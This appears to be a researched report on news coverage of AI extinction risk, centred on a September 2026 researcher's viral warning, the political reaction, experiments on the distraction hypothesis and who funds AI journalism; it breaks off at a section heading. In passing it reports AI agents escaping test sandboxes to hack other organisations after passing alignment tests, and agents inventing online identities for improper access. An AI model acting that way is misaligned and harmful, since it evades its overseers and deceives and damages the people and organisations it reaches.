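An annual average can also hide a surge. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that extreme risks get 3% of AI news for 49 weeks of the year and 40% for the other three. If the amount of AI news is the same every week, their average for the year is only about 5%. Critics writing during those three weeks would be right that extreme risks were all over the news, even though they were a minor theme over the whole year.

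### Too much or too little?

Extreme risks were not over-covered as a share of AI news between 2022 and the middle of 2026. About one article in 36 in the 27-country sample mentioned them, and many of those articles were probably about something else. That share is reasonable if AI news should only report what AI is doing to people now, since AI hasn't yet caused a catastrophe, but it is low if AI news should also prepare readers for a danger that most of the specialists in Field's survey took seriously.

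The share of all news was far smaller. None of these studies measured it, but a rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If 2% of all news articles were about AI, and 2.8% of those mentioned existential risk, the result would be

0.02 × 0.028 = 0.00056

or about one article in 1,800. Anyone who thinks that extinction deserves even a small regular place in the news would call this under-coverage. Someone who thinks the risk is imaginary would call it 1 in 1,800 too many.

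The mismatch is largest when coverage is compared with expected harm. About 60 million people die each year, and 0.056% of that is roughly 34,000. In a population of eight billion, an extinction risk of about 1 in 24,000 over ten years has the same expected number of deaths per year. By this standard, anyone who puts the chance of extinction from AI in the next decade above 1 in 24,000 should think the risk got too little coverage. Even the superforecasters' median estimate from the 2022 persuasion tournament, 0.38% by 2100 (about 1 in 2,000 per decade), would justify roughly twelve times as much coverage.

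This standard is weaker than it seems, because most news is unrelated to causes of death and the calculation leaves out how much good another article would do. There was probably too little coverage of extreme AI risks in the years before September 2026, and the coverage may have been too repetitive for a few weeks that month.

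## Why did one extinction warning in September 2026 spread when earlier ones had not?

The alarm of September 2026 began on the evening of 8 September, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had left Anthropic because neither it nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. Better-known people had said much the same since 2023 without causing as much alarm.

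### From a resignation to the White House

Coxon wrote that the two companies were racing to build superintelligence that could improve itself, and were "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade ends. His full argument was narrower. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* explains that he thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake.

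Evan Hubinger backed him on X the same evening, about 80 minutes later according to the times encoded in their post IDs. Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10% and wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* quotes that sentence. Alignment means making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Another Anthropic researcher, Samuel Marks, added that the more senior employees were generally more worried.

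Coxon's post had more than 150 million views less than two days after he sent it. X can count the same person more than once, so far fewer than 150 million people saw it. But it reached people who don't normally follow AI. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* (Forlini, 2026) describes a group chat of reporters, none of whom covered technology, in which an arts reporter asked what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse". The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously.

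Within days, Coxon was on television. He spoke to Anderson Cooper, CBS News and Fox's Bret Baier, and told Ari Melber of MS NOW that it could be "lights out" for humanity. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and long-standing critic of the industry's claims, replied on Thursday with an essay, *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026). He welcomed what Coxon had revealed about AI developers' thinking, but complained that the media rarely separated what Coxon was in a position to know from what he was guessing.

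Politicians reacted just as quickly. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for urgent action (Solender, 2026, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*). Republican Senator Ted Cruz described the risk as "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders organized a private briefing for senators of both parties, with Geoffrey Hinton among the speakers (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Sanders and Representative Greg Casar also proposed a ban on superintelligence. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that their bill would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

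The Republican leaders who controlled the agenda in both chambers were much calmer. The House had only four more days in session before the November elections, and its Speaker planned a vote on a narrow bill about data centres but nothing broader on AI. One senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and told Solender that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

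President Trump dismissed the warning. Asked on 10 September whether he had concerns about extinction, he said, "No, I don't have any" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*). He was worried about losing to China, which he said was about a year behind the United States. Four days later, he blamed a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres in a post quoted in *Trump says US has tools to keep AI safe* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

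By then Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had said that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". In *I Agree With Jacob*, paddo (2026) took this as proof that the two had never disagreed about the facts. On 12 September Amodei published a three-step plan to slow AI development, which Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI immediately endorsed.

### The warnings that came before

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with earlier warnings from inside the industry. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, and Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter to the US government. The table also shows two conditions that changed over the period.

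| Warning | Date | Message | Views on X | Most Americans against data centres? | After AI agents' escapes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | May 2023 | 10–20% chance of catastrophe | – | No | No |
| Leike | May 2024 | Safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" | 6.1 million | No | No |
| Sharma | February 2026 | "The world is in peril" | About 1 million in 48 hours | Just becoming so | No |
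| Staff letter | July 2026 | Government should support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI | – | Yes | Yes |
| Coxon | September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by 2030 | Over 150 million in 48 hours | Yes | Yes |

Hinton spoke to a newspaper and the employees signed a letter, so neither has a view count to compare with the others.

Fortune's journalists used generative AI to research the comparison, although an editor checked the result, so its figures need some care. Paddo put Coxon's 169 million views on 13 September at 28 times Leike's total. That implies about six million views for Leike, which is consistent with Fortune's comparison, but paddo may have taken the number from Fortune. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* gives the July letter roughly 1,400 signatures rather than 1,100, perhaps because more people had signed by then. The main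 finding would survive much larger errors, since even if Sharma's true figure were ten times higher, Coxon's post would still have had 15 times as many views in the same number of hours.

Lichtenberg's claim that the earlier warnings were nearly identical is weaker. Leike's best-known sentence was about one company's priorities, and a reader could agree with it without expecting anyone to die. Lichtenberg also says that no earlier warning brought such an immediate response from both parties. The response may have been faster than any before it, but the 2023 warnings had political effects too. They helped create Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, and legislators in several places drafted bills to constrain the most powerful models.

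Two warnings about AI reached large audiences in February 2026, but they predicted disruption rather than extinction. In his essay "Something Big Is Happening", the entrepreneur Matt Shumer told people outside the technology industry that AI would soon transform their jobs. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, published a scenario in which AI's success causes an economic crisis by 2028. Sharma resigned the same month, so Sharma's small audience can't be explained by the public ignoring every warning about AI.

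### Testing the explanations

Coxon's financial sacrifice became known too late to have started the surge. He left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, and shortly before a stock market listing that could value the company at $2 trillion. He disclosed this on Wednesday, in the interview reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), when his post already had more than 115 million views. The disclosure probably helped him by countering the suspicion that he was promoting Anthropic's shares. He still had a financial interest, though, because he owned part of OpenAI.

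Hubinger's support came early enough to affect how the warning spread. Axios judged that it made the warning "vastly more explosive", and within hours it gave reporters a second story, that a senior employee still at Anthropic agreed with Coxon, who had quit. Seniority can't be the whole explanation, because people who outranked Hubinger had signed the July letter. But that letter asked for tools to control the pace of development, while Hubinger estimated the odds that everyone would die. Almost all the views came after both men had posted, so the view counts can't show how far Coxon's warning would have spread without Hubinger's support.

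Hostility to data centres is a plausible background cause. Polls in February and March 2026 showed a majority against them for the first time. By September, Lichtenberg reports, 64% of Americans in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. People who already resented AI companies may have been readier to believe that those companies were reckless. This could explain why Coxon reached more people than Leike, who resigned before data centres were a political issue. It explains much less of the difference between July and September, because the hostility already existed in July.

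Coxon called the warning's spread "a question of timing". In an interview with Wired, described in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun*, he pointed to the summer's security incidents. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken out of a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and hacked other organisations' computers. The OpenAI incident targeted Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, put the number of agents involved at about a thousand. He told New York City Council that they had scored reasonably well on alignment tests and that OpenAI took days to find out what they had done.

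By August, the public had read about several AI systems escaping human control, something Sharma's readers in February had to imagine. In *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire*, the researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) argues that people had been issuing warnings for years to an unreceptive public, and that these incidents and a run of AI breakthroughs made it more receptive. The July letter is again hard to explain, because it followed OpenAI's disclosure and still had less effect. However, more incidents came to light after the letter. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) reports that in August the UK's AI Security Institute described agents that had invented online identities to gain improper access to real people and companies.

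Coxon's post differed from the letter most clearly in its wording. In his most quoted sentence, he said who was worried, what might happen and by when, and readers needed no technical knowledge to understand it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, rejected the warning but called it a collection of fears "in one well-written tweet". The sentence was also easy to confirm because it was about what AI developers believe, and Hubinger could immediately say that he and his colleagues believed it.

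Coxon's warning irritated reporters who wanted evidence, because he named no dangerous project and published no internal documents. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News objected that he was "not blowing the whistle" on either company, since he revealed nothing the public didn't already know. Forlini thought more detail would have led to more change. That may be true of policy, but a long account of one company's failed safety tests would probably have reached fewer people. Leike's more specific complaint drew about 4% as many views as Coxon's.

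Chance may account for a good deal of what is left. Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal before he posted, and Lambert suspects that he also asked AI safety groups to spread the word. Daniel Kokotajlo happened to appear on Joe Rogan's hugely popular podcast that day. Yet Lambert thinks that nobody involved, including Coxon, expected the post to travel so far. Rare successes are also likely when there are many attempts. If twenty warnings each had a 5% chance of spreading widely, the chance that at least one would do so is

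1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64

or 64%. People would then look for something special about the one that succeeded, even if it was no better than the rest.

The comparison rules out only the financial sacrifice as a first cause. The incidents and the public's hostility made September a better moment than May 2024, and Coxon's blunt sentence and Hubinger's number gave the press something the July letter lacked. The five warnings differ in too many ways to tell how much each of these mattered.

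### Availability cascades

Repetition can also help a warning spread. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "availability cascade" for a chain reaction in which a claim seems more plausible as more people repeat it, whether or not it is true. Coverage in September partly fit this pattern. A Fox News column, republished in WFMD's *AI extinction warnings dominate headlines after ex-Anthropic employee's viral post* (2026), argued that the volume of stories had fuelled a sense of crisis even though the journalists writing them had little idea how serious the threat was.

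Lichtenberg links this to a simpler model, the information cascade, in which people copy others because the others seem to know something. Suppose a warning is initially as likely to be true as false, and people decide in turn whether to endorse it. Each has looked at the evidence alone and judges correctly 60% of the time. The first two people both endorse the warning. The third privately doubts it but endorses it anyway, because two opinions outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position as the third person, so they endorse it too.

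The first two endorsements each multiply the odds that the warning is true by 60/40, or 1.5. The odds are then

1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25

to 1, which is a chance of about 69%. After ten endorsements the chance is still 69%, because the last eight people only copied. If ten people had judged independently and all agreed, it would be 98%. An onlooker who counts ten supporters can't tell which has happened.

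The fact that Coxon's post got far more views than Sharma's is therefore not evidence about whether AI will kill everyone. Kuran and Sunstein's theory also doesn't imply that September's warning was false, since a true claim can spread in the same way.

Hubinger and Marks knew their colleagues, so their endorsements were good evidence of what people at Anthropic believed, though Lambert wasn't sure that most people at the leading AI companies held such views. The endorsements were weaker evidence that the belief was correct, because people who work in the same building and read the same arguments don't reach their conclusions independently. Lambert also thinks that the "religious energy" inside these companies distorts their employees' forecasts.

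The reaction also contained far more dissent than a pure cascade would. Trump, Michael and Marcus all rejected the warning within two days, when agreeing would have been easy. A cascade of belief would have to show up in polls as well as in view counts.

### How long did the attention last?

Coxon's post itself had nearly stopped spreading within a week. It gained more than 115 million views in roughly its first day, about 35 million the next day, and only about 19 million over the following three days.

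News coverage and politics moved more slowly. On 19 September the public radio programme On the Media devoted an episode, *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* (WNYC Studios), to the dispute. Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on 30 September. On 3 October the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, criticised alarm that came without solutions, but said the United States would propose to China a warning system for AI incidents (Stan 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). Two days later, New York City Council held its first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, on a package of AI bills. Coxon told the council that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI (Gioino 2026, *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control*).

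Serious political attention therefore lasted at least four weeks. Forecasters were still arguing about the danger on podcasts in November, but most of their listeners were already interested in AI. Hearings and podcasts are a poor guide to what everyone else was reading by December. Weekly counts of news articles and online searches would be much better evidence.

The first month fits the early stages of Anthony Downs's issue-attention cycle, including the confidence that society can soon solve the problem. Representative Greg Landsman, a Democrat, said the national debt would take decades to fix, but regulating AI was "so straightforward".

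Downs placed arguments about the downsides of a solution in a later stage, but here they began within two days. Trump warned about China, and Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Opponents of regulation had these arguments ready because they had been making them for years.

Concern about human extinction from AI had also peaked and declined before. After ChatGPT's release, more than 30,000 people signed a letter asking for a pause in AI development, and Hinton's warning made news around the world. By March 2026 the subject had faded enough that the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy titled a podcast episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* Less than six months later, it was widely discussed again. This second peak was more than one of Downs's occasional revivals, because AI had become far more capable since the first,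 and AI agents had started breaking into other people's computers.

If interest does fade again, one result of September may outlast it: Amodei promised outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's.

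## Does coverage of extinction crowd out present harms or serve AI companies?

Many critics of the September 2026 coverage thought it did harm whether or not the warnings were true. Some said that talk of extinction takes attention away from harms AI causes now, such as biased decisions, misinformation and pollution from data centres, a claim known as the distraction hypothesis. Others said that the talk helps AI companies by making their products seem powerful. Critics often make both complaints in the same article, but the two claims need different evidence. Extinction coverage could crowd out other AI news even if every warning were sincere, and a warning could help sell AI without drawing readers away from other subjects.

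### The case for distraction

The idea that coverage of extinction crowds out present harms or serves AI companies gained ground in 2023, when the heads of the main AI companies signed a statement about the risk of extinction. A *Nature* editorial was headlined "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar*, a critical reply, quotes that headline.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstructed the reasoning behind such statements. In their version, talk of extinction has four effects:

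- it increases hype and investment;
- technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing that companies should regulate themselves;
- AI companies steer public discussion towards the future;
- politicians write laws for future AI systems rather than present ones.

If it has these effects, the argument concludes, it distracts from real harms.

Swoboda and colleagues judged these claims largely unsupported. They point out that in 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one about catastrophic risk. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Online searches about AI ethics held steady or grew, and organisations working on it continued to receive funding.

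One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme AI risks. A bigger weakness is that every kind of interest in AI rose after ChatGPT's release, so attention to present harms might have grown faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning who reads about extinction.

### Three experiments with 10,800 people

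Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans, with nobody taking part twice.

Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read five about immediate harms or five about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across topics, they had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

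Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. In Study 1, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this "capability" question mixed likelihood with impact, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be if it happened. In Study 3, they asked all three questions.

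The table shows how much reading the extinction headlines changed the average rating, compared with reading nothing. A dash means the article gives no figure.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
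| The same | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The asterisks mark results that stayed statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi allowed for the number of tests. They had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects were real, the usual 5% threshold would still produce about

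69 × 0.05 = 3.5

false alarms, so an unadjusted result means little by itself.

The headlines increased people's worry about catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. They did not reliably reduce concern about immediate harms, and in Study 1 that concern rose. Perhaps reading that AI could kill everyone makes people trust it less in general. Even after reading about extinction, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophe.

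Only the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 suggests distraction, and it narrowly missed significance after the adjustment (P = 0.051). Study 3 was larger and found a small rise, but judging by its reported P-value, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 0.4. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect unlikely, but can't exclude a slight one.

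In a University of Zurich announcement, Hoes summarises the result more modestly than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* notes that Hoes called the warnings "sci-fi doom" when publicising the result, so sympathy for them is unlikely to have biased it.

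### What the experiments leave open

A participant can rate both extinction and misinformation nine out of ten, but reading time is limited, and someone who spends twenty minutes on an article about superintelligence can't also spend them on one about facial recognition. The ten-point scale also seems an imprecise measure of concern, because participants rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate harms.

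Participants also read the headlines only once, whereas in September 2026 extinction warnings filled news sites and television bulletins for weeks. Repeated exposure might have a stronger effect, or people might stop noticing the warnings.

The experiments also don't measure what institutions do. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that they are evidence against a simple form of distraction in individuals, but says they don't settle what happens to institutions' agendas, research funding and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms harder to see.

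For editors' space, the content analyses of earlier years set a rough upper limit. In the 27-country sample, about 1,180 of the 16,312 articles that reported an AI harm mentioned existential risk. If every one of those articles had displaced an article about a present harm, coverage of present harms would otherwise have been larger by

1,180 / (16,312 − 1,180) = 0.078

or about 8%. The true figure was probably much lower, because some of the articles covered both and others displaced stories that had nothing to do with AI. Crowding out must have been worse in September 2026, at least on the evening news, where a long item about extinction uses up much of the 22 minutes. But the story that an editor drops to make room may be about a war or a trial rather than deepfakes.

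Legislators' time is even scarcer, yet the only AI-related vote that the Speaker of the House planned during the September alarm was about data centres. This suggests that extinction had not displaced every other AI issue on the agenda. The British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit is a better example for the critics, since it did emphasise existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues think this was natural for an international meeting, because extinction would affect every country.

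They also concede that some research choices involve a real trade-off. Removing bias from training data addresses a present harm, but on some views of existential risk it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. Finding out how often money has moved from one kind of research to the other would require grant records rather than a survey experiment.

### How a warning can advertise

Critics can argue that doom sells without accusing anyone of lying. In *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, a Fortune column, Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks may be real but argues that a warning can still be an advertisement, "intentional or not". OpenAI and Anthropic both hope for enormous stock market listings, although their business is extremely expensive and its profits are speculative. Serazio argues that investors need a reason to believe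 the technology is worth the money, and that nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could end civilisation. If AI can do that, he jokes, "it can surely handle some work emails". He adds that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development came before hundreds of billions of dollars of investment.

Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment.

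Warnings might help companies in other ways too. Bode says "doomsday rhetoric" exaggerates what the software can do, prepares the way for laws that protect existing companies from competition, distances executives from their bad decisions, and distracts the public from duller problems, such as regulators who no longer do their job. Lennard finds the timing suspicious because the chief executives spoke up just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines.

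Reporters also get much of their information from the industry. Chief executives are the most prominent commentators in AI coverage, and in 2023 Alex Hanna and Emily Bender complained in Scientific American that too much AI research came from corporate laboratories or from academics with industry funding. So the companies supply a large share of both the warnings and the evidence for them. Because the catastrophe they warn about has not happened, customers cannot sue them over it.

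The companies' advertisements give this charge only limited support. Landymore (2026), in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*, describes a July commercial in which Anthropic presented itself as a company that asks the "hard questions" about AI. That is direct evidence that at least one company saw value in associating itself with the danger. But Serazio studied more than seventy recent AI commercials and reports themes of empowerment and efficiency, with AI shown organising book clubs and writing children's fan letters. If fear sold AI to ordinary customers, companies would presumably use more of it, though investors may find it more persuasive.

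### Critics who blame someone else

Other critics of the coverage think the warnings come mainly from ideology. Torres says the companies' founders wanted to build superintelligence to create a "posthuman" civilisation that would spread across the universe, and that profit became a major motive only after ChatGPT's release in 2022. On this account, much of the fear is sincere. Torres complains that journalists report the danger of AI escaping control but not the founders' goal, which Torres believes would almost certainly end the human species even if the AI did what the founders wanted.

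Nirit Weiss-Blatt attributes what she calls the "AI panic" to philanthropists and activists. In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, written before the 2026 alarm, she traces the warnings to two overlapping movements. One is the rationality movement, which grew up around online forums about better reasoning. The other is effective altruism, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. She says three rich donors, Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, were responsible for the spread of hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk from AI.

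Newsrooms had their own reasons to cover AI's worst-case scenarios. Weiss-Blatt quotes a Guardian journalist who said that an article on these scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on AI's best cases.

These accounts partly conflict. Weiss-Blatt's campaigners want to stop or slow the companies, so it is odd to describe their warnings as the companies' advertising. The accounts also overlap, because many people who run AI companies took their ideas from the same movements. Weiss-Blatt cites Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong and has said that its ideas heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. A chief executive could have learned to fear superintelligence from that forum before learning that the fear impressed investors.

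### Does the marketing charge hold up?

Many people who warn about extinction have no commercial interest in doing so. Swoboda and colleagues note that academics, politicians and charity workers signed the 2023 statement alongside the chief executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak freely, and Jacob Coxon gave up Anthropic shares.

People who give something up may still have other interests. Bode points out that Coxon had already made a small fortune and had spent only four months at Anthropic. Academics who study AI's dangers may also gain grants and fame when people worry about those dangers. Paul Christiano warned that "most people could die" while announcing a move to OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). A sincerely worried person might make that move, but the warning still came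 from someone who was becoming affiliated with an AI company.

A company that used extinction as a sales pitch would be taking a large risk. Cove reported in *Anthropic researchers warn AI could 'kill all humans' within a decade* that the September warnings brought demands for urgent regulation. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products. Lennard acknowledges that AI shares fell during the alarm, though a few days of trading are weak evidence of whether a reputation for dangerous power attracts investment in the long run. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, around the time of the 2023 warnings. But ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the worry than the idea that one caused the other.

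Bode's answer on regulation is that companies may want certain rules. Suppose a safety law costs every AI developer $20 million a year. A company with $20 billion in revenue would lose 0.1% of it, while a start-up with $20 million would lose all of it. A large company could therefore sincerely ask for regulation and gain from it. This argument works for licences and expensive audits, but not for the bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar proposed, which would have banned the product that the largest companies were racing to build.

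In 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop employees telling the authorities about safety risks. This also fits poorly with the simplest version of the charge. Swoboda and colleagues take it as a sign that OpenAI wanted less talk about harm of every kind. But it is consistent with a subtler strategy, in which executives talk freely about a distant catastrophe but keep specific failures quiet. Reporters can guard against this by asking executives who warn of catastrophe what their company's latest safety tests found.

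A warning that is good for business may still be true. Smoke alarm makers profit when people worry about fires, but fires are a real danger. If an executive would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning is no evidence either way. Listeners should then hold the same estimate of the risk as before they heard it, not a lower one.

Executives' intentions mostly have to be inferred. Anthropic ran the commercial, and the companies' plans for stock market listings are public, but the claim that executives warn of extinction to raise money is a guess based on timing and convenience. Confirming it would take something like an internal email or a marketing plan. Lennard declines to guess, arguing that the talk is convenient for the companies whatever their leaders believe. Coxon's testimony is more direct. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026)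 quotes him as writing that the warning was "not a marketing stunt" and that many executives and senior researchers choose milder words in public than in private. If he is right, the companies have been toning down the warnings they are accused of using as advertising. He wanted people to believe the warning, so he could be expected to deny that it was marketing, but he had worked with the people he was describing.

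### Who pays for AI journalism?

Charities concerned about extreme AI risks pay for some of the reporting on AI, which also raises the question of whether coverage serves their interests. The best-known example is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose fellows have worked at CBS News, Time and MIT Technology Review, according to its *Fellowship* page.

Trace, a public database of AI safety grants, records nearly $26 million in gifts to Tarbell since 2022. Coefficient Giving supplied 89% of this and Jaan Tallinn 8%, and both also fund work against extreme AI risks. *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (Tani, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Tarbell was about to expand. *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Tarbell's first grant was $480,000 for *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey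 Newton, and that NPR will get another $250,000 for a separate project.

Funders with quite different interests also pay for journalism. *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) and *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (Axios, 2026) describe two of OpenAI's funding commitments. The Pulitzer Center, a journalism charity, supports investigations of AI's current effects.

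| Funder | Recipient | Amount promised in 2026 | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell Center | NPR and others | $10 million by the end of 2027 | Reporting on AI |
| OpenAI | Lenfest Institute | $10 million, half of it in product credits | AI fellowships in news organisations |
| OpenAI | American Journalism Project | $8 million over two years, including $3 million in credits | Local news |
| Pulitzer Center | Nine journalists | Up to $25,000 each | Investigations of AI's present effects |

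OpenAI hopes its funding will earn it goodwill, though the money isn't specifically for stories about AI risk. One of its executives told Axios that such partnerships "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". In *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Pulitzer Center accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives" and of capturing the media through grants.

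Tarbell has attracted the most criticism. OpenAI complained to NBC News that an article by a Tarbell-funded reporter mentioned the Future of Life Institute without disclosing that it is a Tarbell donor. NBC later added a disclosure, according to a Semafor report that Roush quotes. Supporters of faster AI development believe that newsrooms are accepting free labour and favouring an ideology in return (Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*). Tarbell answered that attempts to discredit its journalists proved why its funding mattered, but this did not address the missing disclosure.

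The Future of Life Institute's gifts make up less than 1% of Tarbell's recorded income. Readers would learn more about Tarbell's interests from a mention of Coefficient Giving.

Tarbell says that it keeps "a strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*, although critical, acknowledges that host newsrooms check fellows' articles as they do anyone else's. The Canadian education researcher Stephen Downes objects that Tarbell has already used its influence by choosing the fellows (Downes). This is a good point, because if a funder mostly picks reporters who take extinction seriously, the coverage as a whole will lean that way even if each reporter writes with complete freedom. The Pulitzer Center could tilt coverage towards present harms in the same way.

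Outside money also affects how much coverage a subject gets. The Examiner notes that NBC took on a Tarbell fellow a month before it announced major layoffs. A newsroom that is losing reporters on other subjects may keep one on AI because donors pay the salary, even if they have no influence on what the reporter writes. Supporters of more AI coverage may welcome this, but it gives donors a share in the editor's decision about which subjects get a reporter.

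None of this establishes that Tarbell's fellows write biased articles. A fair test would compare how fellows and their colleagues at the same outlets covered the same events. Coders who didn't know who wrote each article would judge how prominent extinction was and whether the article included critics' views.

Whenever someone warns of AI catastrophe, Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to ask who is giving the warning, what ideas shaped it, and who pays for that person's work. These questions apply equally to an AI company's chief executive, a charity that thinks extinction is a distraction, and the newsroom. NBC could have answered the question about funding with one sentence in its original article.

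## How do people respond when they are warned of catastrophe or disruption?

News about AI risk is useful only if readers can respond to it sensibly. Someone who reads that the chance of catastrophe is 10% should worry more than someone who reads that it is 1%. Experiments on small risks suggest that few people react this way. Many ignore a small risk, while others react almost as if the worst outcome were certain.

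### Indifference or alarm

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named one of these errors in *Probability Neglect* (2002). When an outcome provokes strong feelings, people tend to react to how bad it would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee had shown this in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001). They asked some people what they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, and others what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful but harmless electric shock. The table gives the median answers.

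| Outcome | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

The outcome is 99 times as likely in the right-hand column. People would pay 18 times as much to avoid a 99% chance of losing money as to avoid a 1% chance, but only about 1.4 times as much when the outcome was a shock. They would pay $10 to avoid a 99% chance of the shock, so a price proportional to probability would have been about 10 cents for a 1% chance.

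Other people make the opposite mistake and treat a small risk as zero. Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey found both reactions in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (1993). In their laboratory auctions, people bid for insurance against losing real money. When the chance of a loss was very small, the bids split between people who offered nothing or almost nothing and people who offered far more than the expected loss.

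An average can hide such a split, as it can with forecasters' estimates. If most people bid nothing and the rest bid too much, the average bid may equal the expected loss and look sensible. Likewise, a survey can show moderate average concern about AI when some people are indifferent and others are terrified.

If people make both errors, a warning of extinction would leave some readers unmoved and alarm others, and few would respond in proportion to the risk. Readers who were alarmed by Evan Hubinger's 10% might have been almost as alarmed by 2%, and those who had dismissed the subject wouldn't notice if forecasters doubled their estimates. The laboratory results are only a rough guide because the experimenters told people the odds, whereas readers of AI news have to judge whether the odds mean anything and whether to trust the person giving them.

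### When fear leads to action

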